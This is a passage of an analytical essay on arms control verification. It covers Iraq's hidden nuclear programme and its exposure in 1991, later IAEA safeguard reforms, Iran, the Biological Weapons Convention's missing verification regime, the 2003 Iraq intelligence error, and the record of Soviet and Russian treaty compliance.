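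Iraq's second enrichment method used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the outer wall. Iraqi scientists had considered centrifuges too difficult in 1981, but from 1988 German specialists sold Iraq secret drawings, technical reports and components, and it planned a plant of 1,000 machines by 1994. Centrifuges are small and use little power, so this plant would have been much easier to hide than Tarmiya. Inspectors could hardly have prevented the German sales, which Davis and Kay treat as a separate failure of export controls.

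### Scale and output

Davis and Kay estimate that the programme used $5 billion to $10 billion worth of equipment and labour between 1981 and 1991, and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* reports ten major nuclear installations, supported by more than 20 factories. Iraq therefore hid a very large organisation, only part of which was at Tuwaitha.

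According to Iraq's declarations, as reported by the Wisconsin Project, the machines at Tuwaitha produced 640 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 7.2 per cent, and those at Tarmiya produced some 685 grams at 3 per cent. Albright gives 4 per cent for Tarmiya, as do Davis and Kay. On either figure, the two sites together had collected about 70 grams of uranium-235, about 0.5 per cent of the uranium-235 in the 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that Iraq wanted from Tarmiya each year.

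Iraq had good reason to understate its success, but its internal papers broadly match its account. Albright analysed monthly progress reports that inspectors seized in Baghdad and found records of constant breakdowns, unreliable parts and beams well below their intended strength. By January 1991 Iraq had installed eight of the 90 separators planned for Tarmiya. The analysts who dismissed calutrons were partly right about how hard it would be to make them work, but wrong to assume that the difficulty would stop Iraq from trying.

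### The crash plan of 1990

Iraq already had highly enriched uranium in the fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. The fuel contained about 41 kilograms of uranium-235, all of it under IAEA safeguards. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership ordered its scientists to build a single bomb from this fuel within six months. They were to dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium and enrich part of it further.

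The IAEA inspected the fuel that November. A Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons that the agency's inspectors had accounted for all the material under safeguards (Hansard, 1990). This was correct, because Iraq had not yet moved the fuel. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert it after this inspection. By December, Iraq had installed a chemical plant in another building at Tuwaitha and hoped to extract 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium within two or three months.

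Inspections could have done little to stop Iraq from turning its reactor fuel into metal parts for a bomb. If inspectors had left at the end of November and returned at the end of May, on the usual schedule of two visits a year, Iraq would have had about 26 weeks between visits. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes the IAEA's own estimates that a state needs one to three weeks to make the parts from fresh fuel, and one to three months from fuel that has been in a reactor, which is radioactive and harder to process. Even at the slowest rate, Iraq could have finished by the end of February, three months before the inspectors returned.

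These estimates assume that a state has already built and tested everything it needs. Iraq had not, and its own schedule was slower. If the chemical plant had started in December and worked as planned, it would have delivered the uranium by about March. Iraq intended to have the metal ready by April, which was still before the next inspection.

Building the rest of the bomb would have taken longer. The IAEA team that later investigated the programme concluded that Iraq could have completed an explosive device by the middle or end of 1991, if it had overcome certain technical problems. Inspectors returning in May would therefore have found the fuel missing before Iraq had a weapon, which might have given other governments between one and seven months to respond.

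More frequent inspections would have helped somewhat. The agency aimed to check fresh highly enriched uranium every month and irradiated fuel every three months, but it inspected less often because its resources were limited and member states resisted. Monthly visits would have given Iraq much less time, though a well-prepared state could still convert fresh fuel within the month.

Unlike the enrichment programme, the crash plan was not something Iraq could have expected to keep secret for long, because inspectors would find the fuel gone. Iraq was relying on a short breakout time, and according to the Middle East Policy Council it meant to present the world with a finished bomb. It had already invaded a neighbour and faced sanctions and a large American-led army, so being caught breaking its safeguards agreement would have added little to its troubles.

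The coalition air campaign began in mid-January 1991 and severely damaged the building that held the chemical plant. This ended the plan, although the coalition did not know that it existed.

### Estimates of the time to a bomb

Published estimates of how far Iraq was from a bomb range from months to several years. They differ mainly because some are for a bomb made from the reactor fuel and others are for one made from uranium that Iraq would enrich itself. They also measure progress towards different goals.

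| Estimate | Source of the uranium | What Iraq would have | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's plan of 1988 | Own enrichment | First weapon | Summer 1991 |
| Iraq's crash plan of August 1990 | Reactor fuel | One weapon | Within six months |
| IAEA team, looking back at the crash plan | Reactor fuel | Explosive device, too large for Iraq's existing missiles | Middle or end of 1991 |
| Davis and Kay | Calutrons | Enough material for a bomb | 18 to 30 months |
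| Albright, with partly enriched uranium as feed | Calutrons | 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium | 1992 at the earliest |
| Albright, with natural uranium as feed | Calutrons | 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Mid-1993 at the earliest |
| Jaffar in 1990, as Reiter reports | Centrifuges | Enough material for a bomb | 1993 or 1994 |

If Davis and Kay's 18 to 30 months run from the bombing in January 1991, they end between July 1992 and July 1993, close to Albright's earliest dates. But Albright thinks the real dates would have been at least a year or two later. He had studied the monthly production reports, while the first estimates relied on inspections of the equipment and what Iraqi scientists said about it.

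A misunderstanding made Iraq's calutrons seem much more productive than they were. In 1991 Iraq declared that its main calutrons at Tuwaitha had an "availability" of 35 per cent. Inspectors took this to mean that the machines worked at full design strength 35 per cent of the time. The Iraqis meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Albright calculated that the machines produced only as much in 1990 as they would have by working at full strength 15 per cent of the time.

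Tarmiya performed even worse. In November 1990, its best month, its eight separators produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, about a twentieth of the design output. At the same rate per machine, the 70 planned first-stage machines would have needed more than 20 years to collect enough uranium-235 for 15 kilograms of weapons-grade material. Albright thinks Iraq could have fixed the problems with enough time and money, so the calculation shows the danger of relying on design figures but does not predict how long Iraq would have taken.

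The reactor fuel was Iraq's faster route to a bomb, but it was enough for one at most unless Iraq found more. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* quotes the IAEA's judgement that the crash plan could have yielded enough uranium for "a single low-yield nuclear device" by the end of 1991. The enrichment plants would eventually have supplied an arsenal. The fuel was the greater military threat in the Gulf War, and inspectors had been counting it all along.

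### How the programme came to light in 1991

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War opened its secret sites to inspectors, which routine safeguards had failed to do in ten years. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, whose ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare all its material and facilities for nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect them. A new UN Special Commission could use intelligence from member states to name other places for the agency to search. Iraq had little choice and accepted three days later.

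In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq said it had nothing to report. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that the agency asked for clarification the next day and received a list of nuclear materials and facilities on 27 April. The list still left out the enrichment programme.

The first inspectors arrived in May. At Tuwaitha, Iraqi staff helped them find the reactor fuel, which the staff had moved during the bombing and buried in pits on farmland. In the suspicious parts of the site, the inspectors found only wreckage. After the air raids, Iraqi workers had removed the equipment, further demolished some of the buildings, and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide what had been there.

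Inspectors learned more at Tarmiya, which American aircraft had bombed during the war without knowing what it was. A pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. In May Iraq told the inspectors that the site made electrical transformers. They noticed that its power supply was far larger than such a factory would need, and took photographs. A veteran of the American calutron plant at Oak Ridge later recognised the layout from these photographs. Around the same time, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge project to separate uranium with magnets.

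Satellite photographs then showed the Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and moving them by truck. On 23 June inspectors tried to enter the military camp at Abu Ghraib where the equipment had gone, but guards turned them away. When they got in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June they arrived without warning at another camp, near Falluja. Guards again refused them entry, but members of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving from the back. Their colleagues drove around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets. Iraqi security men fired on them but did not get the film.

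On 7 July, under threat of further action by the Security Council, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium. It still maintained that it had complied with the NPT and its safeguards agreement. On 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors, the agency's governing body, formally found that Iraq had not complied with the agreement and reported the non-compliance to the Security Council. The finding came after ten years of secret work, and only once inspectors had powers beyond those in the ordinary safeguards agreement. The agency later reformed its safeguards to look for undeclared activities as well.

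Iraq still denied having intended to build a weapon. In September a team led by Kay found the programme's records in two buildings in central Baghdad, one of them across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days because it refused to give the documents back. The inspectors read some of the documents to their headquarters over the telephone. One was a progress report on bomb design. In October Iraq acknowledged that it had done weapons research.

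Iraq hid the crash plan for another four years, revealing it only after General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes as a minister, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Afraid of what he would say, the government handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. By then inspectors had destroyed the main nuclear facilities and removed the reactor fuel from Iraq, but they had not known how Iraq's leaders had planned to use the fuel. After so many false declarations, governments were slow to believe Iraq's later denials, including its true statement before the 2003 invasion that it had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

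## Changes to inspection after the exposures, and the error over Iraq in 2003

According to Hirsch (2004), estimates before the 1991 war put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors then found a programme far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. In response, the IAEA began looking for undeclared nuclear work. Western intelligence agencies remembered how badly they had underestimated Iraq, and by 2002 they were overestimating it.

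### Looking for undeclared nuclear work

In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites and obtain extra information to decide where to look. The agency also began to accept intelligence from member states, something its directors had previously avoided. American satellite photographs helped it identify two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and in February 1993 it asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. Such intelligence can help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but the host can still keep them out. The government supplying the intelligence may also be mistaken, or have its own reasons for making an accusation.

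At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a wider reform called Programme 93+2. Its existing agreements allowed it to introduce some of the measures at once, including environmental sampling, satellite imagery and earlier notice of the design of new facilities. Others needed new legal powers because they covered a state's whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste.

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and a laboratory analyses the dust. Enrichment plants release tiny particles that are very hard to clean up completely, and the mix of isotopes in a particle shows whether the uranium has been enriched. At Tuwaitha, wipes from the declared buildings might have picked up particles from the secret calutrons nearby. But sampling works only where inspectors can get close enough to take a sample and somebody has handled nuclear material, so it would not reveal a team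 designing a bomb on computers. Satellite images can show new construction, but a centrifuge plant may look like any other industrial building.

The measures that needed new powers became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997 as a template for agreements with individual states. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that inspectors can ask to visit any location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for some visits at declared nuclear sites. Under the two-hour rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the building next to the reactor that same morning.

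The Congressional Research Service notes that states must also report their ten-year plans for the nuclear industry and their trade in specialised equipment for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. If a supplier reports selling centrifuge parts and the buyer does not report receiving them, inspectors have reason to ask questions. Comparing reports would not catch smuggled goods or equipment a state makes for itself.

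The agency still cannot search a country at random. It can use the new access only to rule out undeclared work at a place it has chosen or to resolve a specific question, so it needs some idea of where to look. The protocol is also voluntary. It was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements by June 2025, according to the IAEA.

### Uranium traces in Iran

Inspectors used the new tools to uncover hidden work in Iran, but only long after it had ended. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and that September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, as a secret store. Iran had never declared the site and had cleared it by the time inspectors took samples there in February 2019, but they still found particles of processed uranium.

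In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more sites, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, so 24 hours' notice should have been enough, but it kept the inspectors out for about seven months. The samples they took at the two sites in August and September contained uranium particles from both.

The agency's board later asked for a full account of these and other unresolved questions. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) provided it in May. The agency concluded that Iran had run an organised, undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and used undeclared nuclear material in some of it. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the country the next day. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the fighting had not damaged,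 but the IAEA (2025) said that Iran needed to do more before full inspections could resume.

Sampling made Iran's denials much less believable, because a government can dismiss stolen documents as forgeries more easily than it can explain uranium dust. But the stolen archive gave inspectors their reason to look in these places, and they got there more than 15 years after the main work had stopped. The traces were also poor evidence of what Iran intended in 2025.

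### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did not manage a comparable reform. In the early 1990s a group of government experts studied ways to verify compliance, and from 1995 an Ad Hoc Group negotiated a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

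On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He said it would not improve verification of compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The Arms Control Association reported at the time that he also expected it to do little to deter violators.

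The visits to Biopreparat ten years earlier gave Mahley's doubts some support. Even with a defector's account to guide them, the experts had left with suspicions but no proof, so inspectors working from a state's own declarations would probably have learned less. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, defended the protocol at the congressional hearing where Mahley testified two weeks before the rejection. He accepted that the draft was imperfect but thought completing it would make the United States safer.

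The disagreement was about whether a weak check is better than none. A weak check can mislead, as it did in November 1990, when inspectors correctly accounted for Iraq's reactor fuel while Iraq was planning to build a bomb from it. But governments could strengthen nuclear safeguards after 1991 partly because they already had an inspectorate and a set of agreements to build on. The biological convention has neither, so Leonard's argument seems stronger over the long run, even if Mahley was right about what the draft could detect in its first years. The protocol might have failed anyway, because other states were withholding agreement to win concessions that would have weakened the convention.

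Formal work on verification then largely stopped for two decades. In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block an agreement. It did not finish its work in December 2025 and received three more weeks of meetings in 2026.

According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group's draft report at the August session proposed another working group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification. The United States raised questions about whether any arrangements should be legally binding. By the end, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, but agreement on individual paragraphs would lapse if they could not accept the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided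 over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

One of the hardest disputes, over export controls, has little to do with inspectors. Some states want easier access to materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The final session opened on 7 December 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the delegates adopt the draft, they will have agreed only to keep discussing verification.

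### President Trump's AI verification proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons and that his government published no plan. In Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states complete their annual returns and could flag worrying research. He said AI might support "eventual" verification measures but did not describe a system.

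Fluegel thought diplomats were focusing too much on the proposal's technical weaknesses. Washington had resisted verification for decades, and now its president was calling for it. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged the parties to act before the opportunity passed, though by December 2025 he already saw it passing. The American questions about legally binding measures in August 2026 suggest that the speech did little to change the government's position.

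Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a modest system that would compare states' annual returns with public information such as patents, budgets and scientific papers. It might flag a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing, and human analysts would decide whether to ask the government about it. But of the 113 states that submitted returns for the period the paper discusses, 74 kept theirs restricted, so a system trained on public data would have less information about the more secretive states.

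A programme like Biopreparat would be hard to detect, because its institutes could publish their civilian research and keep the rest secret. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) calls proposals to use AI for detection or verification "largely untested". *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) argues that AI is useful for finding patterns but that people must still judge whether a state has complied.

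The lack of inspectors also makes it hard for an innocent state to clear itself. Bijl, Cürük and Ding write in *The INTENT Framework* that Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop pest from aircraft. The parties ended up disagreeing about whether the convention even covered insects. In Iraq, inspectors had far more access, but several governments still reached the wrong conclusion.

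### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Iraq created part of the problem in 1991. The CIA later reviewed its own mistake in a report that became public in 2012. According to passages quoted by Time, Iraqi leaders panicked when inspections were more intrusive than they had expected. They secretly destroyed many of the forbidden items they had not declared, along with the records that could have shown inspectors what had happened to them.

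After Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over documents proving that it had been lying for four years. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but Western analysts paid more attention to the lies and reasonably wondered what else Iraq was hiding.

The CIA review found that analysts did not spend enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. PJ Media (2012) reproduces the review's judgement that Iraq's account by the end of 1995 "was, for the most part, accurate". According to another passage, quoted in Time, Iraq's clumsy attempts to be more open even "seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal" evidence. Once analysts took both the production of documents and the failure to produce them as signs of concealment, Iraq could do little to persuade them.

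The inspectors' accounting method added to the confusion. They compared the weapons and materials that Iraq had made or imported with the amounts it could prove it had used or destroyed, and called the difference "unaccounted for". Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in 2002 and 2003, gave the Security Council the example of about 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for chemical agent. He warned against assuming that it existed, though he could not rule it out. Politicians often treated such gaps as hidden stockpiles.

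Inspectors had a fuller account of Iraq's nuclear programme, and by 1997 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of material for weapons. But Iraq continued to obstruct other inspectors, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years. Koch and colleagues, who generally favour firm enforcement, consider the bombing counterproductive. It left Western governments to judge Iraq mostly from its past behaviour, satellite photographs and the claims of exiles.

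### From suspicion to certainty in 2002

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials were much less willing to risk underestimating Iraq again. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney declared that Iraq had resumed its efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. He cited Kamel among his sources, though Kamel had died in February 1996.

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged, in a joint assessment for policymakers called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. An important piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which Iraq had secretly pursued before 1991. Specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case for a revived programme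 convincing.

The CIA published an unclassified version a week before Congress was due to vote on using force. Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between the two texts. The public version omitted many of the original's doubts and qualifications, so anyone who read only that version would have thought the agencies were surer than they were.

Officials also held contradictory evidence to a stricter standard than supporting evidence. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2009) records a claim by Tyler Drumheller, a former CIA official, that Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, had told the agency there were no active weapons programmes. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice later said that Sabri was a single source whose story nobody could corroborate. That was a sensible reason for caution, but the government relied largely on one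 defector, codenamed Curveball, for its claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons.

Iraq's history of cheating only partly explains the error of 2003. According to Drumheller, the White House was not interested in Sabri's account because it had already decided on "regime change". In 2008 John Rockefeller, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent". But the CIA had been making worst-case assumptions about Iraq since the Clinton years. An honest mistake probably made it easier for officials who wanted a war to exaggerate the threat.

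### The inspectors' findings and the war

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and ordered it to make a full declaration. Inspectors returned later that month, with the right to go almost anywhere. In December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages and said it had no forbidden weapons. The United States and Britain cited the declaration's omissions as further evidence that Iraq was hiding something.

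The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. They thought the aluminium tubes were for rockets, and they had concluded that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged. The FBI later decided that the forger had wanted money, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Outside intelligence had helped inspectors find Iraq's secret sites in 1991, but in 2003 inspectors showed that some of the intelligence was wrong.

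Blix's findings were less favourable to Iraq. His inspectors found missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, which Iraq had begun to destroy under their supervision. He still had unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons, and told the council that the remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years. Koch and colleagues are unsure whether the two inspectorates differed in emphasis because they viewed enforcement differently or because Iraq had been more open about its nuclear work after Kamel defected. The nuclear inspectors also had an easier task, because enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves lasting traces, while a small stock of germs could be almost anywhere.

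The United States and Britain did not wait, and invaded Iraq with a small group of allies on 20 March 2003. They then sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of weapons experts, to find what the inspectors had supposedly missed. The group's principal adviser, David Kay, who had led the search for Iraq's nuclear documents in 1991, admitted in a January 2004 article published by Brookings that the team had expected an easier job. In September 2004 the group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so the invading governments were right to distrust his intentions even though they were wrong about what he had.

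### Iraq's part in the misjudgement

Captured records, summarised by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, show Saddam trying to convince the UN that Iraq had no banned weapons, because he wanted it to lift the sanctions. In one conversation, Iraqi leaders wondered whether inspectors would "roam for 50 years" in search of weapons that did not exist. These records conflict with the common explanation that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons. He did tell his American interrogators in 2004 that he had worried about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was, which would have been a reason to leave some doubt.

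Both accounts could be true, since Saddam Hussein needed Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had the weapons and the Security Council to believe it did not. He also misjudged what inspectors could find and how the United States and its allies would respond, according to Pincus (2012). Iraq might have helped itself by explaining the secret destruction of 1991 at once, handing over every surviving record and letting its scientists speak freely. It did some of these things, but usually late and under pressure, so each concession made it look as if it had been caught again.

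### Missed violations and false accusations

Governments judging whether a treaty partner is complying can miss a violation, as they did with Iraq before 1991, or accuse a state of a violation it is not committing, as the United States and Britain did over Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003. For any given amount of evidence, if officials demand stronger proof before they act, they will accuse fewer innocent states but miss more violators.

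Missing a violation can leave the countries that keep their promises in far more danger than they know. If Iraq had waited a few years before invading Kuwait, the coalition might have faced a country with a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union spent the first 14 years of the biological weapons treaty building an arsenal while other parties gave up theirs.

According to Time, the false accusation led to a war that killed 4,486 American troops, 318 from allied forces and untold thousands of Iraqis. It also made later warnings from American intelligence harder to believe. It may have made disarmament less attractive to other governments with hidden weapons, because Iraq had given up its nuclear programme and was invaded anyway. In 2008 President George W. Bush called the intelligence failure the biggest regret of his presidency.

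Koch and colleagues write that the invasion "certainly resolved the compliance issues" but that "the price was enormous". By then there was no nuclear violation left to resolve. Their argument about the threat of force is better. They think it may be the most effective way to make an unwilling government comply. Iraq let the inspectors back in 2002 while American forces were preparing to attack, and it probably would not have done so otherwise. But once inside, the inspectors were producing the evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

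Better inspection can reduce both errors at once, because it gives officials evidence beyond a state's reputation. But the harm from a mistake also depends on what governments do next. If they had responded to their suspicions about Iraq by giving the inspectors the extra months Blix wanted, being wrong would have done them very little harm.

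## What past violations say about future ones

A critic of arms control who predicts cheating from past violations has to assume that the known violations are typical, either of states in general or of one state. Koch and colleagues make the general claim, writing that agreements of the past century "that were never violated are rare indeed". The narrower claim, that Moscow habitually violates its agreements, has had more influence in Washington. Much of the evidence for it comes from a series of official reports that began in January 1984.

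### The American case against Moscow

The US government sends these reports to Congress, and the early ones dealt only with the Soviet Union. In the first, the Reagan administration accused Moscow of keeping a biological weapons programme and of violating the ABM Treaty and SALT II, an unratified 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers. By 1985 the administration counted nine violations. Ford (2020) reviewed the whole series in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* while he was an assistant secretary of state. He points out that the first report did not separate binding treaties from political promises, so the administration listed both the secret biological weapons programme and a failure to give notice of a 1981 military exercise as violations.

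Ford found that Moscow's conduct changed as its relations with the United States changed. In the last years of the Cold War, it settled several complaints and accepted inspections. From the 2000s, it stopped complying with a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, restricted observation flights it had agreed to allow under the Open Skies Treaty, and secretly developed a cruise missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned. Over the same years, it kept its agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, including New START, a 2010 treaty that capped each country's deployed warheads. Ford concludes that Moscow treats many of its obligations as optional when it sees the United States as an adversary, which is when the United States most needs Moscow to keep them.

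This pattern is more useful than a count of violations because it suggests when to expect them. But it has exceptions. Soviet leaders approved the expansion of the biological weapons programme in 1971, when relations were improving, and the programme continued through Gorbachev's thaw. Ford's evidence also consists of accusations by one side, and American officials were probably more willing to accuse Moscow when relations were bad.

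In *The INF Treaty and New START*, a collection of his papers from 2014 onwards, Schneider (2026) sees less variation. He calls the violations "numerous and consistent" over forty years, and says they became worse under Vladimir Putin. He cites a bipartisan commission set up by Congress, which found in 2023 that Russia had broken or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement with the United States in the previous twenty years. Recent events have strengthened his case. New START inspections stopped in March 2020, Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. According to Schneider, the State Department said in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's main limits more than once in the last few years. Ford's best example of Russian compliance therefore looks weaker than it did in 2020, although Russia apparently exceeded the limits after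 inspections had stopped.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START, the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the conventional forces treaty with stabilising competition between East and West. Between them, Ford and Schneider accuse Russia of breaking all four. Both judgements can be right, because a treaty may be useful for years before one party starts to cheat.

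### Critics who thought violations were beside the point

In October 1983 a White House memo recommended that President Reagan read "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?", an article by Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming. Both are in *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a folder of staff papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. Wallop believed the Soviet Union was cheating but thought the argument over violations distracted Americans from the growth of the Soviet arsenal.

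One of Wallop's examples was SALT II's rule on new missiles. Each side could develop one new type of intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or carrying capacity differed by more than 5 per cent from that of existing missiles, but the differences did not count as a violation until after the twelfth test flight. The Soviet Union was testing a second new missile, whose carrying capacity differed by more than 200 per cent from that of any similar one, but it had conducted only three tests, so Senator Joseph Biden could say that no violation had occurred. Wallop replied that the missile was a threat either way. He also complained that under an earlier agreement the Soviet Union had replaced most of its single-warhead SS-11 missiles with multiple-warhead types without directly breaking the rules.

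This is a serious criticism of how negotiators wrote the limits, but much weaker evidence that a government will cheat, since a government that can get what it wants lawfully has less reason to cheat. Wallop claimed more broadly that dictatorships use arms control to gain an advantage while democracies persuade themselves that they are safer.

The strategist Colin Gray took the argument further in his 1992 book *House of Cards*. Koch and colleagues quote his "arms control paradox", that worthwhile agreements "are achievable only between states who do not need them". On this view, the rivalry that makes a limit desirable also makes each side unwilling to accept it. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) cites Gray's book and adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process.

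Gray's paradox is hard to test, because supporters can say that the parties to any successful agreement no longer needed it. The INF Treaty is probably the best counterexample. In 1987 the two superpowers still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, yet they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gray's supporters could reply that the Cold War was already ending.

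### Promises kept and charges withdrawn

When the Senate approved the START treaty in 1992, it required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, thought the administration had avoided making the comparison. He had a stake in the requirement because he had worked on the Senate committee that wrote it, but his figures are useful.

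In March 1993 the US administration listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty and one probable violation. In one case, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers, although the treaty required them to be moved separately. The Soviets themselves told the United States about nearly 200 such trips. In another case, inspectors found two missiles at a base that should no longer have had them. Hafemeister judges that none of the six violations was militarily significant and attributes most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure. He contrasts them with the 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers the Soviet Union destroyed. Those missiles could carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times as many as the United States removed.

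The probable violation is harder to dismiss. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty covered. Only then did American officials learn that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had these missiles, 72 in all. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239, so its declarations had left out nearly a quarter of the combined total, and American inspectors had not discovered the rest. The Soviet government said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect. American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. The US government still concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith.

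The treaty's later history is also less favourable than Hafemeister's count. INF inspections ended in 2001. According to Ford, Russia probably began secret work on the banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s, about when Hafemeister published his article, and started flight tests in 2008. The inspections may have restrained Russia while they lasted. But by 2004 Russia was openly saying it wanted to end or change the treaty, so it might have started the work even with inspectors in the country.

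The American reports also included at least one false charge. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. These waves weakened less when travelling from the Soviet test site than from the American one in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal American one unless scientists corrected for the difference. In 1983 Wallop accused some geophysicists of lobbying for a more lenient correction because they disliked the results of the old one. In 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably cheated, and Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. Joint measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 supported the lenient correction, and George Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Ford, who generally judges the Soviet Union harshly, agrees that the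 measurements showed it had not been cheating.

### Why nobody has a reliable base rate

The base rate of treaty violations is how often states cheat across all comparable agreements, including little-remembered ones. It is hard to find because compliance attracts so little attention. Hafemeister calculated that the administration wrote about four pages on violations of the INF Treaty and a fifth of a page on compliance with it.

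Koch and colleagues studied four cases, all of them violations, and concede that critics might call the sample skewed. They nevertheless conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheating than democratic ones, although one of the violators they studied was Weimar Germany, a democracy. They may be right, but to show it they would also have to count the authoritarian governments that kept similar promises.

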